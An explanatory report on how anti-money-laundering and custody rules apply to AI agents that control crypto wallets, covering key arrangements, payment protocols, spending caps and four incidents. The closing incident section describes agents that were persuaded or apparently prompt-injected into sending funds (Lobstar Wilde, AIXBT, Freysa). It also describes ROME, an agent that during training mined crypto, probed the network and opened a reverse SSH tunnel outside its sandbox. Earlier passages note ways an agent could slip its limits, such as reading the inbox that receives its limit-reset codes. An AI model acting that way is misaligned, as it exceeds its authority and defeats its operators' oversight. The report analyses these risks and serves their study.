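# How money-laundering, identity and custody rules apply to AI agents that hold crypto

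## Wallets, agents and the rules on laundered money

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to choose and take actions toward a goal, and companies have begun to give them cryptocurrency wallets. An agent with a wallet can send money at any hour without a person approving the payment. Money laundering is disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income, and the rules against it work mainly through banks and other businesses that hold or move money for customers. Those businesses must find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments. When an agent pays directly from a wallet it controls, there may be no such business involved, and it is then unclear who could notice a criminal payment, stop it or be held responsible for it.

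### Keys, addresses and transfers

A cryptocurrency exists only as entries in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend together. To spend it, a user needs a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from an address on the ledger. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the key *k* is a random whole number of up to 256 bits. Wallet software multiplies a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve by *k* to get a public key, *K* = *kG*. It then typically uses a hash function to turn *K* into a shorter string, the address. Each step is quick to compute, but no publicly known method can reverse it in practice, so seeing the address doesn't let anyone pay from it without *k*. A laptop can create a key in a fraction of a second, offline and without anyone's permission.

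To make a payment, the wallet software writes a message that names an amount and a destination, and computes a digital signature from the message and the private key. Computers called validators (miners, on Bitcoin) check the signature against the public key, without learning the private key, and confirm that the funds are there. One of them then adds the payment to the next block of the ledger. Validators do this work for rewards and fees, according to *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. A valid signature proves that the signer had the private key, but not whether the signer was a person or a program.

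Bitcoin records unspent amounts from earlier payments rather than account balances. If a user holding a single amount of 1 bitcoin pays out 0.3, the payment uses up the entire amount and creates two new ones, 0.3 for the payee and a little under 0.7 in change for the user. The miner gets the difference. Ethereum and Tron record a balance for each address, so tokens of one kind mix as soon as they arrive in a wallet.

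Anyone with a web browser can look up an address and see what it received and sent, when, and to which other addresses. The ledger contains no names, because nobody has to register an address. This is usually called pseudonymity. An address may later be linked to a name, most often because its user deals with an exchange that has checked an identity document, and investigators can then attribute the address's past payments to that person. Users make this harder by opening new addresses and abandoning old ones. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standards against money laundering, gives an extreme example in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026): North Korean hackers who stole nearly $1.46 billion in February 2025 passed the proceeds through more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets, among other channels.

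A completed crypto transfer is also hard to undo. A bank that has paid the wrong person can often get the money back, because the two banks involved keep the accounts and can correct them. No single participant can correct a blockchain in this way, so the money returns only if the recipient signs a new payment. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, count this among the properties that make crypto a more dangerous tool for an agent than ordinary currency. They mention an agent named Lobstar Wilde that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip.

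### Who holds the key

Whoever can use the key controls the crypto, because a payment requires nothing else. An exchange usually keeps the keys itself and gives each customer a login and a balance, much as a bank does. It can check the customer's identity, refuse a withdrawal or lock the account. Two customers of the same exchange can pay each other without leaving a trace on a blockchain, because the exchange usually only updates its internal ledger.

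In a self-custodied wallet, which regulators call "unhosted" or "self-hosted", only the user holds the key. The company that wrote the wallet app has no copy of the key and cannot block a payment. Wallets for agents are not always clearly self-custodied or custodial, because in some designs a wallet company must co-sign payments and in others no person can read the key.

Much of the money that moves this way is in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, nearly always the US dollar. FATF put the value of all stablecoins at $316 billion in October 2025. Usually a company issues one token for each dollar it receives and destroys the token when a customer redeems it for a dollar. The issuer knows the customers who buy from it directly, typically exchanges and institutions, but the tokens then circulate among people it has never dealt with. The issuer can still block an address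 from moving them, though some stablecoins, such as DAI, lack this function.

Stablecoins also dominate crypto crime, making up 84 per cent of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025, according to an estimate by the analytics company Chainalysis that FATF repeats. This figure does not measure how much stablecoin use is criminal. Illicit stablecoin transactions for the whole year, about $129 billion, came to less than the $156 billion that FATF gives for a single day's stablecoin trading, although trading volume is not the same as payments and Chainalysis can count only the crime it knows of.

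A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds according to rules in its code. A user sends it a transaction, the validators run the code, and the result is recorded on the ledger. For example, a contract might hold a buyer's money and release it when a named third party confirms delivery. Stablecoins are smart contracts that keep a list of balances and process a payment by lowering one balance and raising another. Marino and Juels stress that once a contract is on the blockchain, usually not even its author can change or delete the code. Any powers the author wrote into it at the start are equally permanent. The issuer of a dollar stablecoin can often freeze its own token because the contract contains a function for doing so, whereas nobody can freeze bitcoin at an address because it has no issuer.

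### Why people give agents wallets

Unlike older trading programs, which follow fixed instructions, a current AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, uses a language model to work out the steps, and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a crypto wallet. The operator, meaning the person or company that deploys the agent and sets its goal and permissions, might give it a wallet to buy data, rent computing power or trade tokens around the clock. Marino and Juels list ready-made kits for this, such as AgentKit from the American crypto exchange Coinbase, as well as x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins.

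The usual argument for agents using crypto rather than bank accounts is about identity. Banks open accounts for people, companies and other legal entities, whose identity they must check, and an agent is none of these. *When AI agents start making payments* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, who said of agents in March 2026 that "they can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet". FinTech Weekly (2026) argues that an agent cannot satisfy "know your customer" (KYC) checks, but a wallet is created from a private key without any identity check.

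Coinbase has an interest in the argument because it offers wallets for agents, but the technical part is right. The word "own" is the weak point, because software can control funds but only persons can legally own them, so the money in an agent's wallet presumably belongs to somebody else. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, similarly makes the point that existing US law cannot hold the agent itself responsible when something goes wrong.

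Agents do not have to use crypto. *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the payments company Ant International introduced a business account in September 2026 from which agents can move money within set permissions. The customer is a business, which the provider can identify in the usual way. Banks can also refuse to let agents move money, whereas an agent with its own key can send crypto without a bank's consent. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents may not move their customers' money, though authorised services may still read balances. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, called open access for outside agents "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*,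 2026).

### What the rules require, and of whom

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules took their international form in 1990, when FATF issued recommendations against laundering drug money. Governments write these recommendations into national law; FATF does not enforce them itself. The European Union's first AML directive, in 1991, required banks to identify clients, monitor transactions, keep records of them and report suspicious ones, and these duties are still the core of the EU's system. *From cash to crypto* (Minto, Kosse and colleagues, 2026) traces how the EU then expanded both the duties and the list of businesses they apply to. Client identification became full KYC, which includes finding out who ultimately owns or controls an account. The EU extended the rules to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and casinos in 2001, and to crypto exchanges and companies that keep customers' keys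 in 2018.

The rules apply to these businesses because they are intermediaries, which see both the customer and the payment and have a licence or a reputation to lose. A criminal payer and a criminal payee have no reason to report a payment. Minto and colleagues make this point about cash, where only those two are present, and they expect self-custodied crypto to offer the lowest chance of detection after cash. It may suit criminals better than cash does, because nobody has to carry it across a border. Their argument is conceptual rather than empirical, but it makes one feature of EU law look odd. The EU's 2024 regulation caps cash payments for goods and services at €10,000 to steer larger sums towards monitored channels, but it has no similar cap for payments between self-custodied wallets.

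FATF acknowledges that its standards do not explicitly subject transfers between two unhosted wallets to AML controls, because obligations fall "on intermediaries rather than on individuals". There are exceptions, notably for sanctions. Laundering money is a crime whatever wallet is used, but no business is involved in these transfers that would have a duty to check for it.

FATF wrote that passage about people and companies, so we can only infer that an agent's wallet falls into the same gap. The inference is complicated because FATF's example of such a transfer has two wallet users "acting on their own behalf", while an agent generally acts for an operator. If the operator counts as the user, the agent is simply an unusual way for the operator to make the transfer, but if the agent pays on behalf of many customers, its operator may look more like an intermediary.

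### One payment made two ways

Suppose a small company owes a foreign supplier 5,000 dollars and pays by bank transfer. Its bank checked the company's registration and owners when it opened the account. When the bank receives the payment instruction, it compares the payee with sanctions lists and uses software to look for odd patterns. It then debits the company, and the supplier's bank credits the supplier. Aldasoro and colleagues observe that customer checks can take place at the moment the accounts change, because the business that changes them must also do the checking. Either bank can hold the payment and ask questions. If it becomes suspicious, it must report to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports.

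Suppose instead that the company holds $5,000 of a stablecoin in a self-custodied wallet and the supplier also has one. The company's software signs an instruction to the stablecoin's contract. The validators check the signature, and the contract lowers the company's balance and raises the supplier's. The validators update the accounts, as the banks did in the first case, but they are a scattered group with no customers, and none of them is answerable for the entry. Nobody has asked who either party is, and nobody has a duty to report. The payment looks the same on the ledger whether an employee or an agent signed it.

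Other businesses are involved less directly. The company may have bought its tokens at an exchange that has checked its identity, and the supplier may sell them at another. FATF wants exchanges to collect the names of payer and payee even when the other side of a transfer is an unhosted wallet. The issuer can also freeze the tokens if the police ask in time. But an exchange can see little of a payment made several wallets away, and a supplier who spends the tokens directly never needs to sell them. FATF reports cases in which people bought prohibited goods with stablecoins and did not cash out, but says data on how common this is remain limited. FATF had earlier tried to measure transfers between unhosted wallets, but the data companies' figures differed too widely to be definitive, so the size of this gap in oversight is unknown even for human users.

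### When the holder of the key is software

When a person signs a payment, the police can find, question and prosecute that person even if no bank monitored the payment. An agent can sign without any person knowing of the payment. Any remaining oversight then depends on several separate matters, starting with who besides the agent can use the key, set a spending limit or veto a payment. A company with that much power over the wallet may count as a regulated business, in which case it has AML duties and somebody has to identify the operator or whoever is behind the operator. Liability is a separate question, since a court may know exactly who deployed an agent and still have to decide whether that person is liable for a payment nobody foresaw. After the payment, tracing and freezing the funds depend on the ledger, the issuer and the off-ramps, the businesses that turn crypto into ordinary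 money or goods.

A break at one point in this chain does not by itself put the funds out of reach. An issuer can freeze a stablecoin at an address without knowing whose address it is, and a prosecutor can charge an operator even if no regulated business ever dealt with the wallet.

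## How an agent signs payments and who else can stop them

A language model only produces text, so it cannot pay anyone by itself. Other software has to turn the text into a transaction, and the transaction has to be signed with a key. All of this software runs on machines that someone controls, so several people and companies have a chance to stop the payment. The number depends mostly on where the key is kept.

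An operator might give its agent $40,000 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle, to trade tokens at a profit. The agent would also pay for its own computing from the same wallet.

### From a decision to a settled transfer

When the agent decides to put $2,000 into another token, its model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function, such as "swap", and gives the amount and the token. If the model runs on an AI company's servers, that company can refuse to run the model. The program that connects the model to its tools reads the message next, and the operator can write this program to reject certain calls.

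The tool then builds the transaction. It looks up the contract that will carry out the trade and adds the amount, a network fee and a serial number that prevents anyone from submitting the transaction twice. The money has not moved yet, because the transaction has not been signed with a key.

Many agent wallets check the transaction against the owner's rules at this point. In the agent wallet from Cobo, a crypto custody company, the last step checks whether the payment would take total spending over a limit for the past hour, 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days. The software then allows the payment, denies it with a reason, or holds it until the owner approves. Coinbase and Circle also compare each transfer with sanctions lists and block any match before it reaches the blockchain. This does little to stop a launderer who keeps opening wallets, because a new address isn't on any list.

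The wallet maker MetaMask describes a design in which the agent holds only a login key and a separate key controls the funds. The second key stays in an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrators cannot read. A program in the enclave checks the login, applies the rules and signs the payment. Someone who steals the login key can request payments within the rules but cannot get the key that controls the funds.

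The signed transaction then goes to the validators. One validator can leave it out, but another will probably include it, so this usually only delays the payment. The last check is in the USDC contract, which rejects the transfer if Circle has frozen the address.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a chain of delegation in which the operator relies on the agent, and the agent relies on a model, a wallet company and other services with their own suppliers. Many of these companies can stop a payment, but few have the information to judge one. A wallet company can see the amount and address but normally does not get the model's output, which contains the reasons for the payment.

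### Three arrangements for the key

With a provider-shared key, a wallet company holds all or part of the agent's key, or must co-sign its payments. An operator-held key sits on a machine the operator controls. Protected hardware creates an enclave-held key so that only the agent's program can use it and no person can read it. The type of key determines what each party can do with the $40,000.

| | Provider-shared key | Operator-held key | Enclave-held key |
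|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sign | The agent and the operator, through the wallet company's system | Anyone with the key: the operator, usually the agent, possibly a thief | Only the agent's program |
| Who can refuse to sign | The wallet company, under its own rules or the operator's | The operator, if its software checks payments first | Nobody, beyond the rules in the program |
| Who can copy the key | Nobody, unless the company offers export | The operator and anyone else with access to the machine | Nobody, if the hardware works as intended |
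| Recovery after a loss | Often through the wallet company | Only from a backup | Only by a method that the developers built in |
| Records besides the ledger | The company's records of logins and requests | Whatever logs the operator keeps | A certificate showing which program ran, and the host's records |

### When a wallet company shares control

Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallet in February 2026. The agent logs in with a one-time code sent by email and can then send, trade and pay, but the key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) still calls the wallets "non-custodial", meaning that the user, not Coinbase, controls the money.

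That description is based on how the system signs, which Coinbase's *Security* explains. Each request includes a proof made with a second key, held by the developer or the user's device. Coinbase passes the request to an enclave on Amazon's servers, where a program checks the proof, decrypts the wallet's key, signs and returns the result. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the keys are isolated even from Coinbase's own infrastructure. If all this works as described, Coinbase cannot spend the $40,000 alone, but it can stop the agent from spending it by refusing to pass on the request. Coinbase also wrote the signing system, so users have to trust the company to some extent. Whether such a company is legally a custodian is a separate question.

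A developer who loses the second key can delete it and create another in Coinbase's web portal. This restores access to the money, but it also means that someone who gets into the portal account could use it to reach the wallet. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* also advertises key export for developer-controlled wallets. An operator that exports the key can sign with other software and bypass Coinbase's limits and sanctions checks. The ledger would not show that this had happened.

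Circle splits the key instead, using multi-party computation (MPC). Two machines each hold a share and produce a signature together without either one obtaining the whole key. In a simple version, the private key is a sum, *k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂. Each machine computes its part of the public key, and the parts add up to the full public key because *k*₁*G* + *k*₂*G* = *kG*. To sign, the machines exchange intermediate results and produce a single ordinary signature. Coinbase used this kind of 2-of-2 split between itself and the developer before it moved to enclaves, according to its *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*.

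A split key protects against a thief who breaks into one machine, but it divides control only if different parties run the two machines. Circle runs both by default, but says it cannot sign without a secret that the developer creates and keeps. It makes a similar promise for its agent wallets, where the user's login authorises payments. A developer can also run one machine while Circle runs the other. The developer's software must then approve every transaction, so either side can block a payment. Large customers may run both machines, which is effectively the same as an operator-held key.

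Recovery also varies among Circle's wallet products. Users who forget their PIN can regain access by answering security questions, but a developer who loses the secret and has no backup permanently loses access to the wallets.

If the $40,000 went missing from a wallet of this type, the company could have useful evidence. Coinbase's portal gives operators usage data and security monitoring, and its records might connect a payment to a login and an email address, though an email address is not a verified name.

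### When the operator holds the key

An operator can also store the private key in a file on its own computer or rented server. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, gives the open-source framework OpenClaw as an example of software in which the model controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. Storing the key this way is quick to set up. Coinbase's *Wallet Types*, an older comparison, lists setup times of a few seconds for a key that the developer alone secures and ten minutes for a split key.

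No outside company checks a payment before it reaches the network. The operator can write limits into the payment tool, but an agent that can read the key file could bypass them by signing with different software. So could an intruder or an employee with access to the machine. If $15,000 of the $40,000 went to an unknown address, the signature would prove that one of them had used the key, but not which one. The operator's logs might show who it was, if the operator kept them and did not alter them.

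### When only the program can use the key

Coinbase also uses enclaves, but there the operator or user has a credential that makes the enclave sign, whereas nobody has one for an enclave-held key. The agent's program starts inside the protected hardware and generates the key there. The hardware then issues an attestation, a signed certificate that identifies the exact code by its hash, so that outsiders can check which program controls the address. Marino and Juels give the example of ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, which partnered with the blockchain network Oasis to let developers run "trustless" agents in such hardware and have them trade on Ethereum.

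After sending the $40,000 to such an agent, the operator can take it back only if the program has a withdrawal function or a contract holding the funds gives the operator its own rights over them. If the server fails and the developers have not arranged for another enclave to take over the key, the money may be stuck permanently.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this protection. It is a survey for IC3, a group of universities and companies that researches cryptocurrencies. Users must trust that the manufacturer built the hardware as promised and kept no copy of its keys, and attackers may find a flaw in the hardware. An attestation identifies the code, but it gives little assurance to someone who does not know what that code does. The company that hosts the server can interrupt the program and restore an earlier state, which erases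 everything the agent has recorded since. If the agent's daily spending total is part of that state, a restored copy might spend the same allowance again. An enclave also cannot tell whether a web page that the agent reads contains instructions from a fraudster, and an agent that followed them would sign a bad payment with a valid key.

### Paying for computing with x402

The agent also has to buy computing, and it might pay through x402. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of HTTP, the web's basic protocol, included for payments that browsers never made. Coinbase describes an x402 payment in nine steps.

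1. The agent asks a seller's server for, say, an hour of computing.
2. The server replies that it requires payment and names the price, the payee and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment of $3 and sends the request again with the payment attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain for sellers, to verify the payment.
5. The facilitator returns the result.
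6. The server does the work.
7. The server asks the facilitator to settle.
8. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and confirms it.
9. The server delivers the result to the agent.

In the third step, the agent usually signs an authorisation rather than a complete transaction. The authorisation permits the USDC contract to move $3 from the agent's address to the seller's, and somebody else submits it and pays the network fee. According to the custody company Fireblocks, it covers one transfer of a specific amount and leaves no standing permission. Coinbase describes a variant in which the agent authorises a maximum and the seller charges only for what the agent used.

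The wallet company can block a payment before it is signed, and the seller can refuse it afterwards. The facilitator can also decline to verify or settle it, but Cloudflare, which supplies infrastructure to websites, notes that facilitators are optional and hold no funds, so a seller can submit the payment itself. Nobody in the transaction has to ask for a name. Base, a blockchain that Coinbase's agent wallet uses, advertises that an agent needs neither human approval nor an account with the seller.

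For very small payments, Circle collects many authorisations and settles only the net amounts on the blockchain. This saves fees, but the public ledger presumably does not show each purchase, so Circle's own records would matter more than they do for an ordinary transfer.

### What an AP2 mandate adds

An x402 signature doesn't prove that the operator wanted the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google and a group of payment companies introduced in 2025, is meant to record that intent in a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what a person has authorised. AP2 works with ordinary payment methods as well as crypto.

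In Google's original design, the trading agent's operator could sign an "intent mandate" allowing the agent to buy up to $300 of computing in a week at no more than $3 an hour. The agent finds a seller, which commits to exact terms in a "cart mandate". If the operator is present, it approves these terms too. Otherwise, the intent mandate is its only authorization for the purchase. The payment company then receives a "payment mandate" showing that an agent was involved and whether a person was present. If the operator later disputes the bill, the parties can compare the purchase with what the operator signed.

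Gong writes that the question for delegated payments is whether every important step stayed within the mandate. AP2 could supply evidence on this, but a mandate does not restrict what the key can sign. An agent that can sign freely for the $40,000 can still pay someone who asks for no mandate, and the blockchain will accept the transfer. AP2's protection therefore depends largely on how many sellers and payment companies require a mandate. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026.

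### Automation and autonomy

Reppel and Nickerson present agent wallets as a way to make agents independent, including agents that pay for their own computing in "truly self-sustaining machine economies". Allen and colleagues list a claim of this kind among the common misconceptions about crypto and AI. They explain that AI researchers call an agent autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed instructions, while blockchain developers use the word for programs that outsiders cannot tamper with or shut down. Current agents have a good deal of the first kind of autonomy. A wallet adds automation, because it lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, but it doesn't make the agent more intelligent or prevent outsiders from tampering with it or shutting it down.

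Even if the $40,000 agent pays its computing bill on time every month, the hosting company can switch off the server and the AI company can close the agent's account. An operator that controls the machine can also switch it off. This is true however the operator set up the key, because even an enclave is part of a computer that somebody runs.

Allen and colleagues are right about the wallet, but the ability to switch off an agent does not give full control of its money. After a shutdown, a seller that already has a signed x402 authorisation can generally still collect if the authorisation has not expired and the wallet holds enough funds. With a provider-shared or operator-held key, the operator can stop the agent and then move the remaining funds to safety. With an enclave-held key, stopping the agent may also strand the money. Somebody must also notice the problem and want to act. An operator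 that uses its agent to launder money has no reason to turn it off, so the decision would fall to a hosting or AI company that may know nothing about the payments. The same survey treats agents that nobody can shut down as a separate, future danger.

### Spending caps and allow-lists

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose before somebody reacts. If a wallet holds $40,000 and the operator caps spending at $1,000 a day, a thief who takes over the agent can take only $1,000 on the first day. The thief can still empty the wallet in 40 days if nobody notices.

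Circle applies a default cap of 100 USDC a month to its agent wallets. That is enough to buy a little computing but too low for trading, so the operator in the example would have to set its own limits per transaction, day, week and month. These limits count USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin. If the agent swaps $30,000 into another token, the limits do not appear to cover later transfers of that token. A cap like this would probably not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip, because the tip was not in stablecoins.

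An allow-list restricts the agent to recipients or contracts the operator has chosen in advance. It can stop a payment to a fraudster's new address, which a cap would let through if the amount was small. But it also blocks payments to new sellers, which an agent needs to make if it shops around for the cheapest computing. The agent can also still buy a worthless token through a permitted trading contract.

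Circle warns of a gap in its controls involving allowances, which are permissions to withdraw up to a certain amount from a wallet. A wallet usually has to grant one before a trading contract can take its USDC. Circle's caps count the full allowance when the agent grants it. But a list of permitted contracts restricts only which contracts the agent calls. To grant an allowance, the agent calls the USDC contract, so the operator needs a separate rule about who may receive one. New rules do not cancel old allowances. If the agent has given a contract an allowance of $20,000, that contract can still draw on it after the operator lowers the cap, without passing through Circle's checks.

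How well a limit holds depends partly on where the software enforces it. An agent may not follow a limit written in its instructions, and a check on the agent's own machine may be open to tampering. Coinbase for Agents connects an agent to a customer's exchange account, where Coinbase already holds the assets. In June 2026 Coinbase compared this to giving the agent a gift card instead of the whole bank account, although it had yet to add limits on trade size and spending. Bulusu's *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reported that Coinbase's servers enforced limits of this kind by November. Because these limits run on Coinbase's servers, an agent cannot get round them by rewriting its own code.

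A smart account moves the limit onto the blockchain. It is a smart contract that holds the funds and controls which keys may spend them. The operator might use its own key to let the agent's key spend up to $1,000 a day, and the contract would then reject any payment larger than what remains of that day's allowance. Coinbase's *Welcome to Wallet API v2* lists "spend permissions" among its features. Allen and colleagues consider such caps a natural fit for blockchains and also suggest circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. A smart account could also restrict a key held in an enclave, because the contract applies its rules to any signature. However, the operator's key can usually change those rules, so a thief would target that key instead.

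### Multi-signature and human approval

A multi-signature wallet is a contract that pays only when enough of its keys have signed, for example two out of three. The operator could give one key to the agent, keep the second and leave the third with a lawyer as a backup. Someone who steals only the agent's key then cannot take the $40,000. Investigators can also learn more from a multi-signature contract than from a split key, because the ledger normally shows which keys approved a payment, whereas a split key leaves only one signature. The contract gives little protection if one person holds two of the keys or if the second signer is a program that approves everything. If the second signer is a person, fast trading is difficult because they won't always be awake to approve payments.

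Human approval can catch a mistake that is within every numerical limit, such as a payment for a service nobody needs, but it takes time. If the agent makes 600 small purchases a day and a person spends 20 seconds on each, checking them takes three hours and 20 minutes. Most operators would probably raise the threshold for approval or begin to approve payments without reading them. Allen and colleagues say small payments repeatedly failed on the web because people found it tiring to decide whether each item was worth a few cents. They expect agents to succeed where people gave up, since users can set a policy once instead of approving every payment. This evidence is about readers making small payments, not managers supervising trading agents, but the burden is similar.

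Companies that sell agent wallets present the lack of approvals as a benefit. Reppel and Nickerson describe an agent that moves money to a better investment at 3 a.m. with "no approval needed", because the owner has already set the permissions. Mao and colleagues rank such arrangements by how much the agent does without approval. At the first level above advice, people approve exceptions to strict limits. At the next, they only review the agent's work from time to time, and at the top they set goals and constraints and approve no individual payments. As an agent moves up these levels, the human decision comes to cover a whole class of future payments, most of which the person will never look at.

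The most important approval is then the one that changes the limits. An agent with a Circle wallet can read its own limits, but Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, requires a one-time code from a human to set or reset them. Circle emails the code, and Stablecoin Insider, a trade publication, points out that it is no longer a control if the agent can read the inbox. Many people want an agent to handle their email, but an operator that gives the trading agent access to this inbox may also be letting it raise its own limits.

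## What agents with wallets have done so far

Four incidents between 2024 and early 2026 have enough public documentation to examine who held the key, what the agent did, who was involved and whether the money came back. Summaries of these incidents often disagree with the accounts of the people who ran the agents. These disagreements can affect whether a reader concludes that an agent, its operator or a thief moved the money.

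| | Truth Terminal | Lobstar Wilde | AIXBT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the key | The developer, later a foundation | Probably the operator, who let the agent sign | The maintainer's system | Unknown |
| What the agent did | Promoted a token that strangers had created | Gave away about 53 million tokens by mistake | Sent about 55 ether to an attacker | Mined crypto on its developers' servers |
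| Who was behind it | A named developer | A named operator; the recipient used an X handle | A maintainer with a pseudonym; an anonymous attacker | A research team linked to Alibaba |
| Whether the money came back | Mostly gifts, so nothing to return | No, the recipient sold the tokens | No sign of recovery | The lost computing time was unrecoverable |

### Truth Terminal and its token

Truth Terminal is a language model that posts on X. The New Zealand developer Andy Ayrey built it in 2024 by training an open model, Llama, on conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen soon gave it about $50,000 in bitcoin. In October 2024, crypto traders created a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), named after a crude internet meme in Truth Terminal's posts. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, whose market value reached $1.3 billion, according to the technology outlet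 Pirate Wires. The agent's share was worth over $1 million, and Agnew notes in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that some people consider it the first AI millionaire.

Truth Terminal did not control the money. Ayrey wrote in October 2024 that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar body, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He also said that the model wrote all its posts, but he told Agnew that he selects among branches of its output, so he had some influence over the posts too.

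CoinGape reported that Ayrey set up a foundation in early 2025 to hold the wallets. That January, Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to sell some of the agent's Fartcoin, another token that its posts had inspired, without disturbing the market. They accepted a private offer that ChainCatcher describes as anonymous. It is unclear whether the committee knew the buyer's identity, which a bank would have asked for first. Anyone who saw the sale on the ledger might have thought an agent had made the trade, although people had decided on it.

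The agent's contribution was publicity, which didn't require it to hold a key. Fans and scammers created thousands of tokens in its honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping the attention would raise the price. According to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the agent into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto.

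The gifts are a problem for anyone who must establish where an agent's money came from. There is generally no way to refuse a transfer to a blockchain address, so strangers can send a well-known agent a fortune without its operator doing anything. Most people who sent the gifts presumably wanted publicity, but a criminal could send tokens the same way.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

Unlike Truth Terminal, Lobstar Wilde could make payments itself. In February 2026 Nik Pash, whom the crypto news site HODL FM links to OpenAI, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency. Its task was to turn this into $1 million, and Pash posted that he had told it to "make no mistakes".

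Strangers then created a token named after the agent, directed the token's fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply, according to ForkLog, another crypto news site. A user on X told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens.

Accounts of the sums differ. Marino and Juels put the intended gift at $100, but the agent posted that it had tried to send $4. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, while SolanaFloor, which covers the Solana blockchain, valued them at about $441,000. Such valuations usually multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, but these tokens were 5 per cent of the supply, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that price for so many at once. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly received around $40,000, or 9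 per cent of SolanaFloor's figure. The same tokens would have been worth almost $550,000 at the higher price that followed the publicity.

The agent's post is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible but wrong explanation of an error. Pash's account begins with the crash of an earlier agent session, which suggests a fault in the software around the model as well as a bad response to the plea.

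Lobstar Wilde ran on OpenClaw, so Pash probably kept the key on a machine he controlled. If so, he could have moved the tokens himself until the agent gave them away. Pash had announced the experiment publicly, so it was clear who was behind the agent. The recipient was harder to identify because he appeared only under an X handle, though an exchange might know his name if he cashed out there.

### Whether someone tricked AIXBT

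AIXBT is an agent that comments on crypto markets. In March 2025 its wallet sent an attacker about 55 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $100,000. Marino and Juels call this a command injection, an attack in which a system treats hostile text as an instruction. They cite a post on Binance Square, the crypto exchange Binance's social platform. The agent's account also posted that it "got baited" into sending the money.

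AIXBT's maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, ruled out "agent manipulation" and attributed the loss to unauthorised access to the agent's control panel, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* adds that the attacker used the control panel to queue two malicious replies, which led to the transfer.

The attacker most likely got in through the control panel. The maintainer, 0rxbt, could presumably inspect the system's records, and the agent's post gave the wrong amount, 30 ether. But 0rxbt had a reason to defend the agent, since traders had to hold AIXBT tokens to use its market analysis. The Block also left open the possibility that the incident was a scam.

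A break-in through the dashboard leaves open whether the model also made a mistake. If the queued replies were messages for the model to answer, it may have followed them and ordered the payment. But the model may have had no part in it if they were finished commands. That would make this an ordinary theft, and the attacker could have emptied a wallet run by a simple script in the same way.

Freysa, an AI agent, is a clearer example of persuasion. In November 2024, a user talked it into handing over a $47,000 prize pool, according to a news report that Marino and Juels cite.

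No issuer can freeze ether, so AIXBT's maintainer could have recovered the money only if the attacker cooperated or an exchange recognised the money when it arrived.

### Mining that nobody asked for

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an agent from an Alibaba-affiliated team, began mining crypto during training, although nobody had given it a financial task. Mining earns coins for computing work. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the training strengthens those that earn a reward.

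Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about probing of the internal network from servers used to train an AI agent, and about traffic that looked like cryptomining. The researchers traced the activity to the agent, after first suspecting a badly configured server or an outside intruder. The alerts had recurred across several training runs, at times that matched episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs showed that it had started the commands itself. None of its tasks required mining or included instructions to mine.

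The researchers also found that the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that can give an outside computer access. They report the tunnel and the mining as separate findings, though Marino and Juels write that the agent opened tunnels in order to mine. The researchers write that the agent acted outside its intended sandbox, the restricted environment for running its code. It mined on their own servers, though the title of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests an escape.

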